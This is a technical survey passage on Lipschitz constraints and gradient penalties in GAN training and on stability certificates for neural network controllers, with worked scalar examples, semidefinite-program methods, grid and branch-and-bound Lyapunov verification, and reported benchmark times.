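*Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation* (2025) reports that the approximate R1 penalty was essential for stable training. Without it, the discriminator's loss quickly fell to zero, meaning that the discriminator separated real from generated samples almost perfectly, and the generator produced only plates of colour. With the penalty, the loss stayed above zero.

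Longer training also showed the limits of R1 in video restoration, which turns a degraded video into a sharp one. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to this task in *SeedVR2*, using a generator and discriminator with about 16 billion parameters together. With the original settings, results deteriorated after long training, such as 20,000 updates. Following R3GAN, they switched to the relativistic loss and added an approximate R2 penalty, and they no longer saw mode collapse. LPIPS, a measure of visible difference from the true video, improved from 0.310 to 0.278, while pixel-level accuracy hardly changed. Because they introduced both changes together, the comparison can't separate the effects of R2 and the relativistic loss, whereas the StackedMNIST experiment does.

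*Adversarial Flow Models* gives evidence that this combination can fail. Lin and colleagues trained a standard transformer from scratch to generate ImageNet images in one step, using the relativistic loss with approximate R1 and R2 penalties. Training diverged at all three penalty strengths they tried, with FIDs between 172 and 178 after 20 epochs. The penalties were therefore insufficient in this setup, but the experiment does not show whether they were necessary, because it did not include a penalty strength of zero.

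Their explanation is that a GAN loss doesn't determine which noise vector should produce which image, so the generator keeps drifting between many assignments that reproduce the data equally well. To favour one assignment, they added a term to the generator's loss that penalises the squared distance between each noise vector and the image it produces. With a suitable weight on this term, FID after 20 epochs fell to about 54. The term also pulls the generator towards returning its input unchanged, so they reduced the term's weight during training. Their largest standard-depth model reached an FID of 2.38 when generating images in one step.

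Having many equivalent generators can't be the whole explanation, because Mescheder and colleagues' theorem allows for a surface of them and still guarantees convergence to some point on it. But the guarantee applies only near the surface, and the drift may prevent training from getting that close.

In *ROAD*, Li, You and Huang (2026) tested penalties and a Lipschitz constraint in the same system. They turned SDXL, a text-to-image diffusion model, into a one-step generator using only a GAN loss. Their critic passes each image through a frozen, pretrained image encoder, mixes the features at random, and scores many parts of the image separately with small trainable transformers.

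R1 is usually applied to the many scores by penalising the gradient of their average, which lets opposite slopes cancel. For example, the scores 5x and −5x average to zero, so the penalty is zero although both scores are steep. Li and colleagues instead penalise the average squared gradient of the individual scores, which is 25 in this example. Computing every gradient separately would take too long, so they give each score a random sign, add the signed scores and compute one gradient of the sum. In the example, equal signs give a squared gradient of 0 and opposite signs give 100. The average is 50, and dividing by the number of scores, two, gives 25.

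They compared this Jacobian R1 with three alternatives, using FID on 10,000 captions:

| Penalty | FID |
|---|---|
| Jacobian R1 | 11.03 |
| Pooled R1 | 12.08 |
| R1 on the encoder's features | 13.65 |
| Finite-difference R1 | 14.49 |

The original SDXL, which takes many steps, scored 19.29 on the same test. Finite differences did worst, so saving computation this way may lower quality, at least for this type of critic.

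The choice of penalty mattered less than the Lipschitz constraint. When the trainable part of the critic used ordinary transformers, training collapsed even with pooled R1. It succeeded once Li and colleagues applied spectral normalisation to every linear layer, limited the scale of the attention scores and scaled down the residual branches. These measures give the trainable part a Lipschitz bound wherever the vectors that attention compares are not too close to zero. The bound does not cover the frozen encoder, so it doesn't limit the critic's slope with respect to the image.

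With the constraint, and with a new random mixing of the features every 5,000 updates, training without any gradient penalty was rougher but did not collapse. This is almost the reverse of the Dirac-GAN, where the Lipschitz limit does not help and the penalty is essential. A likely reason is that the Dirac-GAN describes training near the equilibrium, where the critic is already nearly flat and a limit on its slope has no effect. Far from the equilibrium, the critic can become very steep on generated images, where a constraint on the weights limits its slope but R1 does not. That would also explain why ROAD trains stably without R2, though Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

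## The small-gain test for a learned controller

A limit on the controller's slope can be enough to prove that a control loop is stable, provided that the plant is stable on its own and the engineer knows how strongly it amplifies signals. This differs from the Dirac-GAN, where no upper limit on the discriminator's slope makes the loop between the two networks settle. The stability condition for the control loop comes from the small-gain theorem. Zames (1966), in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*, looked for conditions on the separate parts of a feedback system that keep its signals bounded, without assuming the parts are linear or constant over time.

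### Loop gain

The size of a signal, written ‖x‖ for a sequence of states x, is the square root of the sum of its squared values over all time steps. The gain of a system is the largest factor by which it can multiply the size of a signal. A system with finite gain is stable in the input-output sense. By the small-gain theorem, two stable systems connected in a loop form a stable system if the product of their gains is below one.

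To see why, suppose the plant has gain g, the controller has gain L, and a disturbance e adds to the controller's action. Then

‖x‖ ≤ g · (L‖x‖ + ‖e‖), and therefore ‖x‖ ≤ g‖e‖ / (1 − gL) if gL < 1.

The second step requires ‖x‖ to be finite, so the full proof applies it over a finite time interval and then lets the interval grow. A disturbance of finite size therefore produces a state signal of finite size. An infinite sum of squared states can be finite only if the states approach zero, so the system returns to its equilibrium.

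A controller π with π(0) = 0 and Lipschitz constant L satisfies |π(x)| = |π(x) − π(0)| ≤ L|x| at every time step, so its gain is at most L. Any Lipschitz bound can replace the gain in the theorem, but a loose bound makes the test harder to pass, so a tighter method such as LipSDP helps. If π(0) is not zero, the controller outputs a nonzero action even when the system is at rest, and its gain is infinite. Engineers avoid this by measuring states and actions relative to the equilibrium, or by using tanh or ReLU networks without the bias vectors b.

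The small-gain theorem uses only the controller's gain, which can be finite even if the controller has no Lipschitz bound. For example, x · sin(x) has a gain of at most one because |x · sin(x)| ≤ |x|, but it has no Lipschitz bound because its slope is unbounded.

### A scalar loop

Suppose a plant's state is a single number x and its next state is 0.5x + 0.2u, where u is the controller's action. The plant is stable on its own, since the state halves at every step when u is zero. If the state starts at zero, ‖x‖ ≤ 0.5‖x‖ + 0.2‖u‖, so the plant's gain is at most 0.4. Any controller with π(0) = 0 and a Lipschitz constant below 1/0.4 = 2.5 therefore keeps the closed loop stable.

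No test based only on the Lipschitz constant could allow a higher limit, because the controller u = 2.5x makes the next state equal to the current one. But the test also rejects some controllers that stabilize the loop. The controller u = −5x has constant 5, but it makes the next state −0.5x, so the error halves in size at every step. A controller u = kx multiplies the state by 0.5 + 0.2k, so the loop is stable for any k between −7.5 and 2.5. The Lipschitz test certifies only values between −2.5 and 2.5, half of this range, because it does not take into account the sign of the action.

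With a = 1.1, the state grows by 10% per step under a controller that always outputs zero. That controller has Lipschitz constant zero, so it satisfies every Lipschitz bound, and no such bound can prove stability. The multiplier for the controller kx is 1.1 + 0.2k, which lies between −1 and 1 only if k is between −10.5 and −0.5. The controllers −5x and 5x both have Lipschitz constant 5, but the first shrinks the state to a tenth of its value at each step, while the second more than doubles it.

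The same limits work for a nonlinear controller if the ratio π(x)/x stays inside the range, at least a fixed distance from both ends. The state then shrinks by at least a fixed percentage at every step, even if the ratio keeps changing. If π(0) = 0, bounds on the controller's slope are also bounds on this ratio. An unstable plant therefore needs a two-sided slope bound, which guarantees that the controller reacts in the right direction and strongly enough, but not too strongly. *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems. II* (Zames, 1966) developed conditions for functions confined to a sector of this kind, meaning that their graphs lie between two lines through the origin.

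Alternatively, a simple inner controller can stabilise the plant first. With u = −3x + v, where v is the learned part, the next state is 0.5x + 0.2v. This is the stable plant from before, so any learned part with a Lipschitz constant below 2.5 is safe. An inner controller of −5.5x, the midpoint of the permitted range from −10.5 to −0.5, leaves only 0.2v and allows any constant below 5. This covers the whole range, so in this example the two-sided bound is equivalent to a small-gain condition around the midpoint.

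A controller for an unstable plant can need a large Lipschitz constant. Wei and colleagues limit it to 38 for an inverted pendulum and 84 for a pole balanced on a moving cart. They choose these limits to match or slightly exceed the gain of a standard linear controller, so that the network can react strongly enough. They prove stability separately with a Lyapunov function.

### Bounds on each partial derivative

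Most controllers have several observations and several actions, and a single Lipschitz constant does not show which action depends on which observation. Jin and Lavaei (2018), in *Stability-certified reinforcement learning*, instead use a lower and an upper bound on each partial derivative. Their example is a function with two outputs, tanh(0.5x₁) − cx₁ and sin(x₂), where c is unknown, with |c| ≤ 0.1. Any Lipschitz bound must be at least 1 because of the sine. The derivative bounds also show that the first output does not depend on x₂ and has a slope between −0.1 and 0.6 in x₁.

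The certificate starts by splitting each action uᵢ into contributions qᵢⱼ, one for each observation xⱼ. Changing the observations from zero to their actual values one at a time gives such a split. If the partial derivative of uᵢ with respect to xⱼ always lies between lᵢⱼ and hᵢⱼ, then qᵢⱼ lies between lᵢⱼxⱼ and hᵢⱼxⱼ, and

(qᵢⱼ − lᵢⱼxⱼ)(hᵢⱼxⱼ − qᵢⱼ) ≥ 0.

LipSDP's constraint on a neuron has the same form, with slopes between 0 and 1. Jin and Lavaei then search for a function V(x) = xᵀPx that is never negative, multipliers λᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and a number γ such that

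dV/dt + Σ λᵢⱼ(qᵢⱼ − lᵢⱼxⱼ)(hᵢⱼxⱼ − qᵢⱼ) < γ|e|² − |x|²/γ

for all combinations of x, q and e that are not all zero. Here e is the random noise that reinforcement learning adds to the actions in order to explore. For any policy within the bounds, the sum is at least zero, so the inequality also holds without it. Adding up both sides over time, from a start at zero, shows that the gain from exploration noise to state is at most γ. For a fixed γ, the search is a semidefinite program, so Jin and Lavaei try a small γ and raise it until the program has a solution. Nonlinear parts of the plant enter through similar constraints.

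The certificate depends on the derivative bounds, not the network's specific weights, so it stays valid during training as long as every updated policy respects those bounds. The theorem requires a plant that is stable without the learned policy, so an unstable plant first needs an inner controller to stabilize it.

The test can still reject safe policies. Jin and Lavaei prove that for a linear plant, the program has a solution whenever the loop is stable for every set of contributions within the bounds. The remaining conservatism comes from treating the contributions as independent, although a real policy computes them all from one function.

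### Aircraft formation and a power grid

In their first simulation, four aircraft had to fly at set distances from each other, and each could observe only the distances to its neighbours. In the second, generators in a standard model of the New England power grid adjusted their power to restore the grid's frequency after a disturbance. Existing linear controllers stabilised both systems, and reinforcement learning trained neural networks to improve on them. Jin and Lavaei computed the largest Lipschitz constant that they could certify with three levels of information:

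| Information used | Aircraft | Power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound only | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Also which observations each controller receives | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Also the usual sign of each partial derivative | 2.5 | 1.1 |

The signs of the derivatives account for most of the improvement but have the weakest support. Jin and Lavaei noticed during training that many derivatives were almost always positive or almost always negative, so they narrowed the bounds to match, leaving a small margin on the other side of zero. Derivatives at the states visited in training do not prove a bound for all states, a problem CLEVER shares. The second row is safer because the communication links fix which observations a controller receives, and the training algorithm shrinks the weights whenever the Lipschitz constant exceeds the certified limit.

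The learned networks reduced the cost in a typical run from 58.3 to 41.0 for the aircraft and from 50.8 to 23.9 for the grid, so the certified set contains useful controllers. These results do not establish that neural networks are better than linear controllers in general, because the existing controllers were meant mainly to stabilise the systems, not to minimise this cost.

Jin and Lavaei also trained policies for the grid without limiting their Lipschitz constants. These policies performed slightly better at first. But after about 500 iterations they got worse, until they had lost all their gains and began to destabilise the grid, while their Lipschitz constants kept growing. Policies with the limit continued to behave well. The limit therefore seems to help training too, perhaps because steep policies make the updates noisier and more sensitive to the step size.

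The certificates also assume that the aircraft stays within 90 degrees of level and that the angle differences between generators stay at or below 60 degrees. A finite gain does not guarantee this, because a large enough disturbance can push the angles out of range. A complete local proof has to identify starting states from which the system stays within these limits.

### Computing a region of attraction

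Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, compute such a set from the weights of a trained network. They put a sector constraint on every neuron. For tanh, the ratio of output to input always lies between 0 and 1. These global limits cannot be used to prove stability when the plant is unstable, because they allow every neuron's ratio to be zero, and a network without biases would then output zero and leave the plant uncontrolled.

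The ratio tanh(v)/v has tighter bounds when the neuron's input v stays in a smaller range. If v stays between −0.6 and 0.6, the ratio is at least 0.895, but it can fall to 0.63 if v ranges between −1.4 and 1.4.

The unstable scalar plant with a = 1.1 shows how this leads to a region of attraction. For the controller u = −5 tanh(x), the ratio u/x is −5 near zero, inside the permitted range from −10.5 to −0.5. As x grows, tanh(x) levels off at 1 and the ratio rises towards zero, reaching −0.5 at about x = 10. Beyond that point, the plant adds more than 1 to the state per step, while the controller can subtract at most 1. The region of attraction is therefore the interval from about −10 to 10. Assuming that |x| is at most 9, the ratio stays between −5 and −0.55, so the state shrinks at every step and never leaves the assumed range.

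For a plant with several states and a multilayer network, the method works as follows:

1. Choose a range for the inputs to the first layer's neurons, and calculate the ranges that this permits in later layers.
2. Compute the smallest and largest ratio of each neuron on its range.
3. Use a semidefinite program to find a Lyapunov function V(x) = xᵀPx that decreases for all ratios within these limits. Also require that every state with V(x) ≤ 1 keeps the first layer within its chosen range.
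4. Repeat with other ranges and keep the largest region found.

The states with V(x) ≤ 1 form an ellipsoid. Inside it, the neurons stay within their ranges and V decreases, so the whole ellipsoid belongs to the region of attraction. A wider range leaves room for a larger ellipsoid but loosens the limits on the ratios.

### The pendulum and the car

Yin and colleagues first analysed an inverted pendulum half a metre long, with a motor limited to 0.7 newton-metres. Its controller was a tanh network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons and no biases, trained by reinforcement learning. Gravity's torque depends on the sine of the angle, so they treated the difference between the angle and its sine as another function in a sector. For angles up to 0.73 radians (about 42 degrees), this difference is at most 8.7% of the angle. The motor's limit also fits into a sector. The resulting ellipsoid is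 a proven region of attraction for the nonlinear pendulum, not just for a linear approximation of it.

The ellipsoid cannot extend past 42 degrees because the proof assumes this limit. The true region may be larger, but the motor also limits it. At 80 degrees from upright, gravity's torque exceeds the motor's maximum of 0.7 newton-metres, so a pendulum at rest there would fall whatever the controller did.

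In the second example, a network of the same size steers a car along a lane at 28 metres per second (about 100 kilometres per hour). The analysis has to hold for any error in the steering system with a gain of up to 0.1. Yin and colleagues compared a description of the neurons that used only the sector limits with one that added "off-by-one" constraints, which use limits on a neuron's slope to relate its values at successive time steps.

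With the added constraints, the program had a solution for first-layer input ranges up to 1.4, compared with 0.67 without them. At a fixed range of 0.6, the constraints raised the determinant of P⁻¹ from 320,000 to 1.1 million. The ellipsoid's volume is proportional to the square root of this determinant, not to the determinant itself as Yin and colleagues state, so the certified region grew by a factor of about 1.9 rather than 3.4.

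### Conservatism and cost

The basic small-gain test takes the least computation because it needs only one number for the plant and one for the controller. But it rejects many stable loops and can't be used on an unstable plant without an inner controller. Jin and Lavaei's program adds one multiplier for each action-observation pair. The program's size does not depend on the number of neurons, so a larger network can add work only in bounding the policy's derivatives.

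Yin and colleagues' program has one multiplier per neuron, 64 in their examples. It can handle an unstable plant directly because it includes the weights, which determine how the network reacts. The off-by-one constraints also add one row and column to P for each neuron. For the car's four states, P grows from 4 × 4 to at least 68 × 68, and its unknown entries from 10 to at least 2,346. Every change to the weights requires a new analysis. Jin and Lavaei had already objected that earlier methods relying on the weights quickly become intractable as networks grow.

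Jin and Lavaei's certificate covers every policy within the derivative bounds, including those that training has not yet produced. Yin and colleagues certify only one finished network, but they identify a set of starting states from which the system provably returns to equilibrium.

### Training under stability constraints

A certificate computed after training may fail, so later work builds the condition into training. For a scalar plant, the condition can be simple because a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases has only two slopes, one for positive states and one for negative states. *Training Dynamics and Induced Preconditioning of ReLU Policy Gradient for Scalar LQR* (Rodriguez-Gil and Uribe, 2026) gives limits on the step sizes and starting weights under which, with high probability, every controller produced during training stabilises the plant and training converges to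 the best slopes.

With more states, the stability condition contains products of the unknown weights and the unknown matrix P, so the joint problem is no longer a semidefinite program. In *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024) instead alternate between an ordinary reinforcement-learning step and a semidefinite program that projects the controller back into the set they can certify. They certify a disk margin, which measures how much the loop's gain and timing can change before the loop becomes unstable. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) trains a controller together with a certificate of dissipativity, a broader property that includes gain bounds like Jin and Lavaei's. According to *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025), designing controllers with quadratic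 constraints is still conservative.

Kamal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids*, apply such constraints to a small power grid with diesel generators and wind turbines. After a sudden rise in demand, the turbines can release energy from their rotating blades to support the grid's frequency. For many simulated disturbances, the researchers computed the least control effort that keeps the frequency within its limit, and then trained a network to imitate these solutions. Training alternates between three steps:

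1. Update the weights by gradient descent to imitate the computed solutions.
2. Solve a semidefinite program for P and for auxiliary variables that stand for products of the weights with the inverse of P and of the multipliers. In these variables, the stability condition is convex.
3. Increase the pressure on the weights and the auxiliary variables to agree.

In a detailed simulation with 33 nodes, a power imbalance of 0.75 megawatts lowered the frequency from 60 hertz to about 59.35 without the neural network. With it, the frequency fell only to about 59.5, the safety limit. In a simpler experiment, a linear controller trained only to imitate the computed solution kept the first dip within the limit, but the frequency then began to diverge. Training with a stability constraint prevented this.

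The proof applies to a linear model with four states, while the detailed grid simulation is nonlinear and, in one test, had two learned controllers acting at once. Training also stops when the weights and auxiliary variables agree to within a tolerance, so the final weights need a separate check. The analysis leaves out biases, and a tanh or ReLU network without biases outputs exactly zero at equilibrium. But Kamal and colleagues report that they could not force the network's output to be exactly zero when there was no disturbance, and they added a rule that replaces small outputs with zero. The proof does not include this rule, which makes the control action jump.

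### Changing the controller during operation

Switching between two stable loops can make the system unstable. Repeatedly applying the earlier matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) shrinks every vector towards zero, and so does repeatedly applying its transpose. But alternating between the two makes some vectors about 100 times longer every two steps.

*Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps* (Saccani, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate, 2026) uses gains to decide when it is safe to switch controllers. Each controller is stable by construction, like the policies in *React to Surprises* (2025). It uses a model of the plant to work out the latest disturbance and reacts to that rather than to the state. If the model is exact, the controller's actions do not affect the disturbance it works out, so any finite controller gain is safe as long as the plant is stable or an inner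 controller stabilises it.

Each new controller starts afresh and treats the current state as a new disturbance. Let g be the plant's gain, m the new controller's gain and |x| the size of the state at the switch. The switch can then add at most g(m + 1)|x| to the size of the later state signal. Saccani and colleagues give each switch a budget r and permit it only if

g(m + 1)|x| ≤ r.

The budgets must shrink fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite, and all controllers must share an upper limit on their gain. With g = 2 and r = 0.6, for example, the new controller can have a gain of up to 2 if |x| is 0.1, but only 0.5 if |x| is 0.2. If |x| is 0.3 or more, the old controller has to stay in place.

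Saccani and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots passing through a narrow gap, with an attempted update every two time steps. Over 50 runs, the average cost was 35.1% lower than with a controller trained once in advance, and 40.3% lower when sudden pushes disturbed the robots. Part of this advantage comes from extra computation during operation. The optimiser can stop early when time is short, because the stability guarantee holds even if the new controller isn't optimal. However, the guarantee requires an accurate model. With a wrong one, the controller's actions affect the disturbance it calculates, which closes the feedback loop again. They leave protection against model errors to future work.

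## Checking a Lyapunov function on a grid of states

Yin and colleagues could prove with one semidefinite program that V decreases throughout an ellipsoid, because both V and the limits on the neurons were quadratic. This doesn't work for a more general Lyapunov function, such as a neural network. A computer can evaluate V at only finitely many of the infinitely many states where it has to decrease. A Lipschitz bound makes a finite check sufficient by limiting how much the decrease can change between neighbouring points. The bound determines how many points the proof needs, but it does not make the loop stable.

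### The grid rule

Let D(x) be the amount by which V falls in one step from state x. Suppose that D has a Lipschitz constant of at most K, and that every state in the region is within a distance τ of some grid point. This distance is the grid's covering radius. For a state x whose nearest grid point is p,

D(x) ≥ D(p) − K · ‖x − p‖ ≥ D(p) − Kτ.

If D(p) is greater than Kτ at every grid point, V therefore decreases everywhere in the region.

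The number of grid points this rule requires grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Suppose D is 0.1 at the grid points and K is 10, so τ must be just under 0.01. If distance means the largest change in any one coordinate, points about 0.02 apart are close enough. The cube from −1 to 1 then needs about 100 points per dimension, or 10,000 points in two dimensions and a trillion in six. In Euclidean distance, the corners of a six-dimensional grid cell are √6 times as far from its centre, so the same values of D and K require 216 times as many points.

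Halving K halves the number of grid points per dimension, which divides the total by 64 in six dimensions. Multiplying V by a small number does not help, because it shrinks the decrease in V by the same factor as K.

### The region around the equilibrium

The rule always fails at the equilibrium, because the state doesn't change there and D is zero. In the toy loop from the first section, the next state is 0.5x and V(x) = x², so D(x) = 0.75x². Between −1 and 1, the Lipschitz constant of D is 1.5. A grid with a spacing of 0.1 has τ = 0.05, so D has to exceed 1.5 × 0.05 = 0.075 at a grid point. The rule holds at 0.4 but fails at 0.3, so it proves the decrease only for |x| of at least 0.35. With ten times as many points, it proves the decrease down to |x| of about 0.1, but no finite grid can prove it all the way to zero.

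One remedy is to analyse the linear approximation of the loop near the equilibrium. Suppose the linear part reduces V by 0.75x² per step and the nonlinear part can offset at most 5|x|³ of this. V then decreases whenever 0 < |x| < 0.15, and the grid only has to cover the remaining states. The other remedy is to guarantee only that the state ends up close to the equilibrium and stays there.

### Learning the plant while staying safe

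In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) applied the grid rule to an only partly known plant. They started with an approximate model and learned its errors with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value and a standard deviation for every input. The standard deviation is small near past measurements and larger elsewhere.

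Let μ be the predicted next state and s its standard deviation. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume a factor β such that, with high probability, the true next state is within βs of μ for all states and actions at once. If V has Lipschitz constant L_V, its value at the true next state is then at most V(μ) + L_Vβs. The condition at each grid point becomes

V(μ) + L_Vβs < V(x) − Kτ, with K = L_V · L_f · (1 + L_π) + L_V.

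To derive K, suppose the state moves by τ, with distances measured in the ℓ1 norm (the sum of absolute changes). The controller has Lipschitz constant L_π, so its action changes by at most L_πτ, and state and action together move by at most (1 + L_π)τ. The plant has constant L_f, so the next state moves by at most L_f(1 + L_π)τ, and V at the next state changes by at most L_V L_f(1 + L_π)τ. The last term in K accounts for the change in V at the current state.

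The proof thus assumes known upper bounds on the Lipschitz constants of the Lyapunov function, the controller and the plant. One can compute the first two, and Berkenkamp and colleagues use the product bound for their ReLU controller. A bound for the plant is harder to justify because measurements can miss a steep region, as CLEVER's samples can. Berkenkamp and colleagues derive one by assuming that the model error is smooth and has a known bound in a norm suited to the Gaussian process.

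K can also be much too large. The toy loop has next state 2x + u and controller u = −1.5x. For x between −1 and 1, the constants are L_V = 2, L_f = 2 and L_π = 1.5. The formula gives K = 12, eight times the true constant of 1.5, because it doesn't account for the controller counteracting the plant. In six dimensions, an eightfold overestimate multiplies the number of grid points by about 260,000.

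In this loop, V is 0.64 at x = 0.8 and 0.16 at the predicted next state. With τ = 0.01, the point passes if the upper limit on V at the next state is below 0.52. If β = 2 and s = 0.05, the limit is 0.36 and the point passes. If s = 0.1, the limit is 0.56 and the point fails, but further measurements nearby could reduce s enough for it to pass.

The algorithm uses such measurements to enlarge the region it can certify:

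1. Improve the controller by gradient descent on its estimated long-term cost, with a penalty for violating the decrease condition.
2. Find the largest level c such that every grid point with V(x) ≤ c meets the condition. The states below this level form the certified region of attraction.
3. Among the states and actions in this region whose next state is also certain to stay in it, choose the pair with the most uncertain outcome. Drive the system there and measure what happens.
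4. Update the Gaussian process and repeat.

If a new controller has a smaller certified region, the previous one is still available. The process needs an initial controller that already stabilises the system in some small region. Berkenkamp and colleagues also use this assumption to deal with the equilibrium. They count the initial controller's actions in that region as meeting the decrease condition, even where V is smaller than the required decrease, so the guarantee there comes from the assumption rather than the grid.

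### The pendulum experiment

The test system was a simulated inverted pendulum whose motor is too weak to recover from large angles. The initial model had too low a mass and no friction, so the controller designed for it was stable only in a small region. The learned controller was a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown considerably and still lay inside the true region of attraction. Control had also improved, and the pendulum never fell during learning.

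The guarantee in this experiment is weaker than the theorem's because Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed β at 2, as the theoretical value was too conservative. This gives a high probability of being right at any single state, but not necessarily at every state at once. For example, a 5% chance of error at each of 10,000 grid points does not imply a 95% chance that the whole region is safe. The experiment also used local Lipschitz constants of V instead of the global one, which is valid and sped up exploration.

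The paper uses the controller's expected long-term cost, V(x), as the Lyapunov function. Without discounting, V(x) equals the cost of the current step plus V at the next state, so V falls by exactly that cost. The paper's experiment discounts future costs by a factor γ, so V falls only if the current cost exceeds (1 − γ)V(x). The grid check would detect a failure of this condition. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2017), which accepted the paper, one reviewer was instead concerned that if cost and risk are the same function, it is difficult to describe tasks in which the most rewarding states lie close to the most dangerous ones.

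Another reviewer pointed out that the running time could be exponential in the dimension, and felt that the paper had dismissed the problem by noting that the computation can happen offline. The paper acknowledges the curse of dimensionality and suggests using an adaptive grid to address it. The reviewers also wanted to see more than one simple test system. The pendulum has only two state variables, so checking a grid of its states still takes little computation.

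Choosing V is also difficult. Berkenkamp (2018) emphasised this in a talk and pointed to follow-up work with Spencer Richards and Andreas Krause, in which a neural network learns the Lyapunov function.

### Bounding the curvature as well

Wei and colleagues reduce the number of points by bounding how sharply V can curve. They bound the Lipschitz constant of every layer, which rules out sharply curving functions that a bound on the whole function would allow. For example, 0.001 · sin(1,000x) has Lipschitz constant 1, but its second derivative reaches 1,000. Their network for V multiplies the input by √γ, passes it through 1-Lipschitz layers and multiplies the output by √γ again, where γ is now the Lipschitz bound chosen in advance.

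With one hidden layer of tanh neurons, the second derivative of V in the direction of a unit vector v is

γ^(3/2) · Σ wₖ · tanh″(zₖ) · (Wv)ₖ²,

where W contains the first layer's weights, w the last layer's, and zₖ is the input to neuron k. No entry of w exceeds 1 in size, tanh″ stays between −0.77 and 0.77, and the squares of the entries of Wv add up to at most 1. The second derivative is therefore at most 0.77γ^(3/2). Each further hidden layer adds at most the same amount. For the more flexible "sandwich" layers in most of the experiments, the limit is about 2.8 times as high. The paper bounds third derivatives in a similar way. ReLU has no second derivative at its kink, so V needs a smooth activation such as tanh, but the controller can use ReLU.

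To see how this helps, let Φ be a smooth function that has to be positive throughout a box with midpoint m, and let r be the distance from m to a corner. With a bound H on the second derivative,

Φ(x) ≥ Φ(m) − ‖∇Φ(m)‖ · r − ½Hr².

The plain Lipschitz rule would subtract Kr from Φ(m), as if Φ could fall at its fastest possible rate everywhere. If Φ(m) = 0.1 and K = 10, that rule allows an r of up to 0.01. If the slope at the midpoint is only 1 and H = 10, the new rule allows about 0.073. The boxes can then be about 7.3 times as wide, which in six dimensions reduces the number needed by a factor of about 150,000.

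Instead of a uniform grid, Wei and colleagues use branch and bound, which works as follows:

1. Start with one box that covers the whole region.
2. Compute a lower bound on Φ in each box, and discard the box if the bound is not negative.
3. Split every remaining box in half along its longest side.
4. Discard boxes that lie entirely inside a small ball around the equilibrium or outside the set to be certified, then return to step 2.

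The boxes stay large where V decreases by a wide margin and shrink only where the margin is small. For the decrease condition, Φ contains the controller, which can have kinks, so the method expands V and the plant separately and uses the controller's Lipschitz bound for the rest.

The procedure can also stop and report success once its upper and lower bounds on the minimum of Φ are within 10⁻⁶ of each other. A run that ends this way does not strictly prove a decrease. For the drone below, the required rate of decrease is 10⁻⁶ times the length of the state vector, which is less than this tolerance whenever the vector is shorter than 1.

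### Verification times

Wei and colleagues trained neural networks as controllers and Lyapunov functions for six simulated systems. Training from random weights often failed on the larger systems, so they first fitted the two networks to a standard linear controller and its quadratic Lyapunov function. They then trained the networks with a penalty at sampled states where the Lyapunov function V was not positive or did not decrease fast enough.

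They compared their verifier with two existing tools. dReal is a general solver for nonlinear inequalities that runs on ordinary processors. α,β-CROWN is a neural-network verifier that also uses branch and bound on graphics processors. It computes bounds for each box by passing linear upper and lower limits through the network's layers, so it needs no preset Lipschitz constant. The times below are for the decrease condition, with one hidden layer of 128 neurons in V:

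| System | State variables | Wei and colleagues | Lipschitz bounds only | dReal | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 0.7 s | 0.2 s | 989 s or over 1 h | 4.4 s |
| Unicycle on a circular path | 2 | 1.9 s | – | 3.8 s | failed |
| Third-order system | 3 | 1.3 s | – | 107 s or over 1 h | failed |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 13 s | over 4 h | over 4 h | failed |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | 506 s | – | over 6 h | failed |
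| Robot arm | 8 | 9.5 h | over 12 h | over 12 h | failed |

With two state variables, plain Lipschitz bounds are fastest because each box takes less work. With four, they did not finish in four hours, while the curvature bounds took 13 seconds. With curvature bounds, the time still grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The arm has two more state variables than the drone, and checking it took more than nine hours, compared with eight minutes for the drone, even with additional local bounds for the arm. Wei and colleagues describe high-dimensional systems as an unsolved problem.

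The comparison with α,β-CROWN is less informative than it looks in the table, because α,β-CROWN failed from numerical or internal errors rather than timeouts, and these don't show how long a working run would take. On the simpler condition that V is positive, it succeeded on all six systems. It was much slower than the new verifier on the drone (14.1 seconds versus 0.8), but the times were closer on the arm (11.2 seconds versus 9.1).

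The times also do not measure the best-known method that relies on α,β-CROWN. In that method, Lujie Yang and colleagues (2024) learned Lyapunov functions and controllers together and used α,β-CROWN to verify them without disturbances. Wei and colleagues ran only the verifier, on their own networks and with disturbances. Neither approach is better in principle, because bounds computed from a network's actual weights in each box can be tighter than limits that hold for every network with the same preset constant.

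Halving the preset constant for V from 1 to 0.5 shortened verification from 506 to 293 seconds for the drone and from 9.5 to 5.1 hours for the arm. Wei and colleagues warn that a smaller constant also scales down V. With the tolerance fixed at 10⁻⁶, part of the speedup therefore comes from checking V less precisely relative to its size.

For the pendulum, the certified region covered 72% of the states under consideration, compared with 23% for the linear controller. This pendulum is easier to control than those of Yin and Berkenkamp, because its motor can hold it at any angle. For the pole on a cart, the figures were 5.4% and 0.2%. The disturbances were also small. The drone's guarantee covers wind that accelerates it by at most 0.003 metres per second squared, and applies only outside a ball of radius 0.12 around the equilibrium.

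The method of Wei and colleagues requires a reliable model of the plant, unlike that of Berkenkamp and colleagues. The two could be combined, since Wei and colleagues' method can treat any proven limit on the model's error as a disturbance. If the limit comes from a Gaussian process, the stability guarantee holds only with the same probability as the limit.

### Networks that are positive by construction

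The right architecture makes it unnecessary to check that V is positive. Pauli and Barreau (2026), in *Joint Learning of Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates*, use a bi-Lipschitz network G, which has a lower as well as an upper limit on how far its output moves:

a · ‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖G(x) − G(y)‖ ≤ b · ‖x − y‖, with a > 0.

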